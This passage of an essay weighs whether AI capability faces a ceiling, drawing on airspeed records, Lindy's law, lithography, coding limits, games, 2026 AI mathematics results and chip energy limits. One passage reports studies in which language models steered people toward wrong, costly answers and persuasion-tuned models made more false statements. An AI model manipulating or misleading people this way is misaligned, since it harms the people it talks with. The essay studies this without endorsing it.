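The first official airspeed record, set in 1906, was 41 km/h. By 1939, aircraft with piston engines and propellers had raised it to 755 km/h. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and by 1989 the fastest piston-engined aircraft had reached only 850 km/h. Jet engines avoid this problem, and the record began to climb much faster soon after they appeared.

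| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with afterburner | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with afterburner | 3,530 |

The SR-71's 1976 record still stands. The aircraft had turbojets, although at top speed some of the air bypassed much of the engine and went straight to the afterburner, roughly as in a ramjet, which uses its own forward speed to compress incoming air. Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the record to ramjets and suggests that they reached a fundamental limit at about 3,500 km/h. Heat did limit the SR-71's speed, but this was a limit of its design. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and the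 uncrewed X-43A, which used a more advanced relative of the ramjet, flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound in 2004. Neither holds the record in the table, because the rules require a crewed jet aircraft that takes off under its own power.

The speed record for crewed aircraft stopped rising partly because few governments still wanted to pay for faster ones. Satellites could photograph enemy territory, and missiles could reach it sooner than any pilot. The trade journal Semiconductor Digest uses the term "Concorde analogy" for cases like this, where physical constraints and economics together stop exponential growth.

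Forecasters could have gone wrong in either direction. An S-curve fitted to the speed records available in 1939 would have put the ceiling far too low, because the data contained no jets. By 1965 the record had risen 3.4-fold in 20 years, and someone who extended that trend would have forecast a speed above 11,000 km/h by 1985, which was far too high. The lack of demand was not obvious in 1965 either, as the American government was paying for the design of a supersonic airliner and Congress did not cut off the money until 1971.

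### How long should a trend be expected to last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks people invoke S-curves too readily, and collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that countries' falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but the world kept installing more. Alexander's third case is an S-curve that researchers fitted to AI data in early 2026.

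Alexander chose these errors because they are striking, so they don't show how often forecasters predict too early that a trend will flatten. The energy agency also presents its projections as scenarios based on assumed policies, not as predictions. Experts have been too optimistic as well. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

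Alexander's more general claim is about what to expect when nobody understands the process behind a trend. He recommends a rule known as Lindy's law: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime. Let T be the trend's age and D its total duration. The share of its life that has already passed, T/D, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will end within a further time t if D is less than T + t, which means that T/D is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of this is 1 − T/(T + t), or

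t/(T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it would end within two more years was therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives t = T, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years. Alexander also describes this median as the average, but the average under this rule is infinite, because the rule leaves a small chance of extremely long durations. The rule gives an 80% chance that the trend will last between about nine months and 63 years longer.

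The answer depends on when the trend began. If it began in 2012, when the computing power used in the largest training runs started growing exponentially, the trend is 14 years old and the chance that it ends within two years falls to 12.5%. The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start asking about a trend once it has become impressive, which may be early or late in its life.

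The same reasoning gives a very different result when applied to the level of performance instead of the age of the trend. Sandberg and colleagues note that a forecaster who knows nothing about the ceiling might reasonably guess that it is twice the present level. If performance is doubling every year, it would reach that ceiling in one year at the current rate, whereas seven more years of doubling would multiply it by 128. They consider the guess about the level less plausible, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top and passes through the middle quickly. But they also urge caution about the rule for durations.

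Lindy's law is therefore only a starting estimate, which even modest evidence should override. It would give an 80-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 160, and everyone knows enough about human ageing to reject that. Alexander agrees that understanding a process is the best way to predict when it will end. He asks people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level to explain either their model of its progress or why they don't accept Lindy's law.

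### When a known mechanism justifies an early call

Wind power shows that engineers can know a technology's ceiling long before they approach it. Once Betz had calculated his limit, they could say that no ordinary wind turbine would ever exceed it, even without data on how turbines were improving.

Epidemics offer a less certain example. A disease can't infect more people than there are in the population. If each infected person at first infects R<sub>0</sub> others, and people mix at random, new infections begin to decline once a share 1 − 1/R<sub>0</sub> of the population has had the disease. For an R<sub>0</sub> of 3, this share is two thirds. So a forecaster may be able to predict the slowdown while cases are still rising exponentially. But R<sub>0</sub> is uncertain early in an epidemic, people do not mix at random, and they change their behaviour when they hear the forecast.

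Partial knowledge of the mechanism can help too. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five imprecise points before the inflection. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. But the exercise was fairly easy because they assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

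Forecasts of oil production show that a sound premise can still lead to a wrong date. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert reasoned that because the amount of oil in the ground is finite, American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, and for decades this seemed to confirm his method. But world production kept rising, and in 2018 American production passed its old peak because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale. The amount of oil that companies can profitably extract depends on technology as well as on how much is in the ground.

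Henderson describes a forecast that looked even safer, because it came from an equation in optics. Chip makers use optical lithography to print circuits, by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The smallest feature they can print is

k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k<sub>1</sub> depends on the lens, the light-sensitive coating and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s, experts believed that k<sub>1</sub> was about 1, that the shortest usable wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and that the numerical aperture could not usefully exceed 0.167. These limits implied a smallest possible feature of about 1.44 micrometres. The experts expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over within a few years, and IBM alone spent more than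 a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

The equation was correct, but none of its three numbers was physically fixed at the value experts assumed. Experts had ruled out larger lenses because they reduce the depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp, and chip makers wanted a depth three times the size of the smallest feature. During the 1980s chip makers learned to work with a depth about equal to the feature size, which allowed a numerical aperture of 0.5, and Nikon and Canon found ways to build the larger lenses. Better coatings and process control reduced k<sub>1</sub> to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research laboratories. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and again expected a replacement within three or four years.

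That forecast failed as well. Flagello reports in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories came to print features one twentieth the size of the wavelength of light they used. That wavelength was 0.193 micrometres, shorter than the supposed minimum of 0.24. The features were therefore about 0.01 micrometres, roughly 150 times smaller than the limit experts had calculated in the 1970s.

The equation's k<sub>1</sub> term does have a true lower limit of one quarter for a single exposure, and Optics & Photonics News' *a roadmap for optical lithography* describes the industry as very close to it. Chip makers kept making finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which increases the numerical aperture, and by building one pattern from several exposures. Machines with a much shorter wavelength took over the finest layers only around 2019, four decades after the first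 predictions.

Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have explained the end of optical lithography as a simple consequence of physics. Belief in a limit might also have helped end it, by persuading firms to stop investing in lenses. Betz's calculation is safer because it rests on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, not on guesses about what engineers will learn to build. Anyone who predicts from a known mechanism that AI capability will soon level off therefore has to show which parts of the calculation are laws of nature and which describe what engineers can do today.

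## Is there a ceiling on how well a task can be done by thinking?

Betz could calculate a limit for wind turbines because a turbine has one function, and a single quantity measures how well it performs. Intelligence has no single function, since people use it to play games, prove theorems, plan routes and win arguments, so anyone looking for a ceiling has to consider each task separately.

### Tasks with a known ceiling

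Checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board) has a fixed ceiling on how well it can be played. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) proved that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. Their computers first found the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion in all. Other programs then searched forward from the start until the lines of play that mattered reached one of those positions. They could ignore most lines, because proving that a player can avoid defeat takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

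The resulting checkers program never loses, so even the most intelligent opponent imaginable could at best draw with it. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player in history, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. A perfect opponent might have punished mistakes that his opponents missed, but judging by his results, he was already close to the ceiling.

Error-correcting codes are a closer parallel to motors, because engineers refined them for half a century against a limit they knew from the start. A code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair the damage done by noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate, its capacity, below which a good enough code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above that rate, no code is reliable. For a radio channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N, the capacity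 in bits per second is

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N).

If a channel's signal is exactly as strong as its noise, the channel can carry one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but gave no practical way to build them. To get only one bit in 100,000 wrong, a simple transmitter without a code needs roughly nine times as much energy per bit as Shannon's limit for a code that doubles the length of the message. In 1993 French engineers introduced turbo codes, which needed about 17% more energy than the limit. Chung and colleagues (2001), in *On the Design of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes within 0.0045 dB of the Shannon Limit*, simulated a code that needed about 1% more than the limit, which gives it the same headroom factor as ABB's record motor, 1.009. The code worked on blocks of ten million bits, which would cause too much delay in a phone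 call, and codes for shorter blocks remain further from the limit.

Mobile networks kept getting faster even after codes had almost no room left to improve, because the formula limits only what a code can do with a given channel. Engineers found better ways to design the networks by using more bandwidth, adding antennas and placing transmitters closer to users.

### How many algorithms have reached their limit?

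An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and mathematicians can sometimes prove the minimum number of steps that any method needs. One example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>k</sup> orders. So every such method needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 8,530 for a list of 1,000 items. Merge sort, a method from 1945, never needs more than 8,977 for a list of that length, so its headroom factor is at most about 1.05.

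This is a design limit, however. If the items are whole numbers between 1 and 100, a program can count how often each number occurs and write them out in order, without comparing any two items.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured progress across 113 families of algorithms, where a family is a set of methods for solving the same problem. They took the families from 57 textbooks and counted a new method as an improvement only if it slowed the growth in the number of steps as the problem gets larger. Progress was very uneven:

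| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because researchers switched from a method whose number of steps grows exponentially to one whose number of steps grows far more slowly.

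Some families of algorithms have certainly reached their optimum. One example is the problem of finding the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 researchers had one that needed about n. For a million numbers, this cut the steps from about 10<sup>18</sup> to about 10<sup>6</sup>. Nobody can improve on this growth rate, because any method has to read every number.

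But Sherry and Thompson do not count how many families have a proven optimum. They mention proven optima as one possible reason why nearly half the families have not improved, along with neglect and problems that remain too hard for any computer. They also don't count a change from one exponential method to another as an improvement, since both are useless for large problems. A family can therefore show no improvement while remaining very far from any known limit. Progress across all the families has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of those then known, but that slowdown is ambiguous for the same reasons.

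Even a method that has stood for decades may not be optimal. Since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, has needed about n log n steps to process n data points. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs about n (log n)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup>. The old method was therefore not optimal in theory, but this improvement has no practical value because, for a billion data points, the change in the formula saves less than one step in a billion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use the new method soon.

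The study covers only exact methods that guarantee a correct answer. It leaves out approximate methods, including most machine learning, so its flat families are no evidence that AI software is close to a limit.

### Chess and Go

Nobody has solved chess or Go, so their ceilings are unknown, but computers have shown that the best humans were well below them. The Elo system, which rates players by their results, converts a rating gap of d points into an expected score for the stronger player:

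1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. By 2025 the program Stockfish had a rating above 3,600 on a leading computer list, which would raise the figure to more than 98%. These percentages are approximate, because programs earn their ratings mainly against one another.

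In Go the gap is even larger. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself for three days. It then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind estimated that a larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185, about 1,500 points above the best human players. At that gap, the formula predicts that a human would score less than one point in every 5,000 games.

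People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, but no one could have told from professionals' results how much better it was possible to play. Assuming that professionals had reached the ceiling would have been the same mistake as predicting the maximum speed of aircraft by fitting a curve to airspeed records set before the jet engine.

A program can play far better than humans and still play imperfectly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, and a strong amateur learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Chess programs may be closer to the ceiling. The best ones draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from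 unbalanced positions.

### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that people are not close to the ceiling in serious intellectual work, even though it lacks the fixed rules and small board of a game. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

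In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement was four pages long and the formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

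These successes extended beyond a few famous problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed OpenAI's release of October 2026. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing and, by Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate, cost $100 to $1,000.

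Quick searches for counterexamples, which can be easy to check once found, don't seem to explain most of the AI results. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the OpenAI results. djbinder likewise finds that they account for about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematics has absolute limits. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from them. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. These limits apply equally to people and machines, and they did not prevent the results of 2026.

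The results show that human mathematicians were not close to the ceiling, but they don't show how much higher it is. The model produced no published result on about nine tenths of the problems OpenAI gave it, and nobody knows how many of those a better model could solve. Success at a task also doesn't guarantee practical consequences. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the OpenAI results, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians have understood the ideas.

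### Chaos and the limits of prediction

People who expect a low ceiling usually point to tasks that involve the outside world. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer trained in computational neuroscience, argues that the world is too complex for even a vastly more intelligent AI to predict. Its example is the weather, where small differences in the state of the atmosphere have large effects later, and no AI could know that state exactly. The essay concludes that AI will probably become no more capable than a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge.

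A simple model shows why intelligence helps so little here. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error e and that the error doubles every d days. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens after

d × log<sub>2</sub>(E/e) days.

If errors double every day and a half, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only 1.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(10), or about five days. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) reports a similar figure from detailed simulations, in which useful forecasts of day-to-day weather could improve from about ten days to about fifteen. The essay's figure of three days is therefore too low, but its principle is sound. Measured in useful days, weather forecasting has a headroom factor of about 1.5.

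Gwern points out that people may be able to control a system they cannot predict. Nobody can predict which way a pole balanced on a fingertip will have fallen after ten seconds, yet small corrections can keep it upright. An AI that can revise its plan as it watches what happens needs much less foresight than one that has to get everything right in advance. The limit on weather forecasts also doesn't generalize to other subjects, because some systems are far more predictable than the atmosphere; astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

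### Are people near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few practical tasks are like chess, at which computers far surpass people. In many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the minimum possible error. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

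In forecasting, the claim concerns a floor that can be calculated only for idealised cases. Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its average score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

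Nobody can do better than 0.21 without information that changes the 70%. But the true chance of an election result is unobservable, so the best forecasters' scores don't show how much of their error is unavoidable.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on its test ForecastBench. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that the models would catch up around November 2026. Parity would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will be meaningfully better. Chess programs also matched the best humans for a time before surpassing them, so the test of the claim is whether AI scores keep improving after parity.

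The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried by text chat to steer them toward a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the suggested answer about 68% of the time with the model and 60% with the humans. The model was also better at steering them toward wrong answers, which cost them money. This is persuasion against people's own interests, though the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals.

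Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%, so the ordinary models were not at a ceiling. The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false statements. The experiment did not test whether models could get people to give up money or power, which is much harder than changing their stated opinions after one conversation.

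### Problems that grow exponentially harder

Another argument for low ceilings comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes. With 20 there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years to check them all. With 25 it would need about ten million years. Faster exact methods exist, but the best general ones still take exponentially more time as cities are added. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

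The writer Ramez Naam applies this reasoning to AI. He notes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot simulate large molecules exactly. He suggests designing intelligence may be similar. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes ability proportional to N², an AI of intelligence 2 could design one of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, only 70% of its own level.

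Gwern answers that an AI could at least copy itself, so it need never accept a successor with 70% of its intelligence, and that it could also use more computers. But the main objection is that results in complexity theory usually concern exact answers to the worst cases of a problem, while people normally need good answers to typical cases. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A similar approach worked for protein folding, another of Naam's examples. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, without simulating every atom.

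The travelling salesman example also supports the case for a ceiling. If a route is already within 0.0474% of the shortest, no superintelligence can shorten it by more than that. Approximation makes the problem practical to solve, but it also means that existing programs leave little room for improvement. A delivery company might still gain by changing the problem, for instance by moving its warehouses.

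Gwern also argues that small improvements can have large effects. If Komodo's expected score of 94% against Carlsen were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who earns one percentage point more than a rival each year has about 60% more money after 50 years, because the advantage compounds.

This reply is strongest for contests, where a competitor needs only to be better than the others. Even there, a low ceiling can remove the advantage, as in checkers, where a perfect player gains nothing against an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. Outside contests, a 1% shorter route saves 1% of the distance no matter how often the driver repeats it. Whether a slightly better AI would have large effects therefore depends on whether it is competing and whether its gains build on one another.

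### Is intelligence specific to its environment?

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet questioned the idea of general intelligence, arguing that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. He wrote that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.

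Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a rule for predicting coin tosses gets the next toss right in one sequence, it gets it wrong in another sequence that is identical up to that point but then goes the other way. Averaged over all sequences, every rule is right half the time.

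Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds. It contains regularities, and some methods can learn many more of them than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to any coin: after M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at

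(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a 5/6 chance after four heads and no tails. A person is more general than the rule and will notice that the sequence HTTHTTHTT repeats, whereas the rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence is likewise broader than an octopus's, since people have walked on the Moon, an environment evolution never prepared them for.

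Chollet also thinks that human ability depends on growing up within a culture. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human skill without studying any human games. But Go is unusually favourable because a computer can simulate it perfectly and determine who has won. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* stresses that nobody can simulate the real world this way, so an AI often can't learn something new about it without waiting for experiments.

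Yudkowsky's reply shows that one learner can be more general than another, but not how general a learner can be. Chollet's position weakens the comparison with motors as much as it supports it. If intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems, it has no overall efficiency that could approach 100%, and a ceiling on one task is no evidence of a ceiling on another.

### Which tasks resemble a mature machine?

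The comparison with motors holds for tasks with a fixed goal and fixed rules where the best methods are already close to a proven limit. Sending data over a given channel, sorting by comparison and planning a route between given cities are examples. Weather forecasting has more room to improve, but most of that improvement depends on better measurements. In chess, Go and mathematics, human performance turned out to be a poor guide to the ceiling.

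Nobody has calculated a ceiling for the work that matters most to forecasts about AI, such as designing machines, writing software and doing scientific research. These jobs combine many tasks, and people can often change the problem when one approach stops improving, as network engineers did when their codes approached Shannon's limit. Premise 4 is that machine intelligence may have a ceiling not far above present systems. The known ceilings support that premise for particular tasks, but they are no reason to extend it to intelligence as a whole.

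## How much room is left in chips, software and computing power?

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the limits of the chips and software that AI systems run on. They often combine the two in one unit, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. If a company trains a model with ten times as many operations as before, using new methods that need only a fifth as many operations for the same result, its effective compute rises 50-fold.

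In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do all mental tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do a fifth of them. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, though, so a tenfold increase may produce a large or a small gain in ability.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far effective compute could grow if regulation, cost and other human constraints did not get in the way:

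| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | about 6, of which 2 with present chip technology | 18 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | about 9 more | 32 |

The estimates of how many more chips could be built are based on energy supply. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI chips by a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's output would multiply this by about another billion.

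This limit is strictly physical and doesn't account for how quickly anyone could build the power plants and factories. The world's energy use, counting all fuels, averages about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, so 3,000 times as much would take more than half the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

### How far chips are from the Landauer limit

The figure of six orders of magnitude for chips comes from a result that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published in 1961. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it forces it into one known state. This halves the number of states it could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much, so the computer has to release heat of at least

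kT ln 2

for each bit it erases, where T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule can pay for at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

To compare this with real chips, Forethought estimated how many bits a chip erases in one arithmetic operation. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought assumed 10. The limit is then about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10<sup>13</sup>, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

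Ten erasures is a low count, because real circuits discard intermediate results at almost every step. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a highly efficient chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each operation on 4-bit numbers. They add that a bit stored with only the minimum energy would be unreliable, because random heat could flip it, and that reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. Both corrections reduce the room that is left:

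| Bits erased per operation | Limit (operations per joule) | Room above 10<sup>13</sup>, in orders of magnitude | Room if reliability costs 10 to 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 6.5 | 4.5–5.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5.5 | 3.5–4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.5 | 2.5–3.5 |

Even the least favourable case leaves a headroom factor of about 300, compared with 1.009 for ABB's record motor.

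Cooling the chip does not avoid the limit. At 3 kelvin, an erasure would release a hundredth of the heat it releases at room temperature, but a perfect refrigerator would need 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to room temperature, so the total energy used would be the same.

Reversible computing might get around the Landauer limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards would have no fixed minimum energy per operation. Its circuits would move electric charge slowly and recover most of the energy, whereas today's chips turn nearly all of it into heat. In the simplest designs, taking ten times as long to charge a wire cuts the loss to about a tenth. But if chips ran ten times more slowly, the same work would need ten times as many of them. Ho and colleagues describe such methods as very hard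 to build with present technology and leave them out of their estimate.

### The limit of present chip technology

Nearly all processors use a kind of transistor circuit called CMOS, whose design limit is much closer than the Landauer limit, partly because chips spend much of their energy moving data. According to rough figures that Ho and colleagues collected, one operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules). Moving a single bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and fetching one from main memory takes about 5,000.

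The energy needed to charge a wire rises with its length and with the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated how short the wires could become and how far the voltage could fall from today's 0.7 volts, using a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew many random combinations of these and other quantities, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy, which lowers the estimate to 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performed 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, so the estimated limit was about 207 times higher.

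Forethought's two orders of magnitude within present technology come from this estimate. It is rough. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a gain of anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising. The estimate excludes chips that compute with analogue signals, send data as light or do their arithmetic inside the memory. Some of these designs could avoid much of the energy used to move data.

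The energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Computing could also become cheaper without becoming more efficient. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chip became almost free, the total cost would fall about elevenfold, to roughly the cost of the electricity. As with solar panels, the limit on efficiency at first does little to restrict how far the price can fall, but it matters more as the hardware gets cheaper.

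### How much better could software get?

Software makes up more than half of the room that Forethought finds on Earth, and it is the least certain part. Nobody knows how few operations it takes to learn a skill, so Forethought compares AI training with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations, because it expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. That gives five orders of magnitude of room. Forethought then added 4 to 10 more for ways software could surpass the brain, for a total of 9 to 15, with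 a midpoint of 12.

The figure of 10<sup>29</sup> operations now looks too high for a model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips begins to waste much of their capacity in training runs of roughly 10<sup>28</sup> operations, about 100 times the scale of the largest runs of 2024. Those runs were therefore around 10<sup>26</sup>. If they have since grown about fivefold a year, the largest of 2026 would be around 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A run of 10<sup>29</sup> may still be possible before long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that by 2030 there will be enough data for runs of 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations.

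Replacing 10<sup>29</sup> with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> reduces the gap between AI training and human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.5, and the midpoint for software from 12 to 10.5. The gap also depends on what counts as equal learning. A language model learns medicine, law and dozens of languages, which no person does in one lifetime. If its training were equivalent to a thousand lifetimes of human learning, the gap would shrink by another 3 orders of magnitude, to 0.5.

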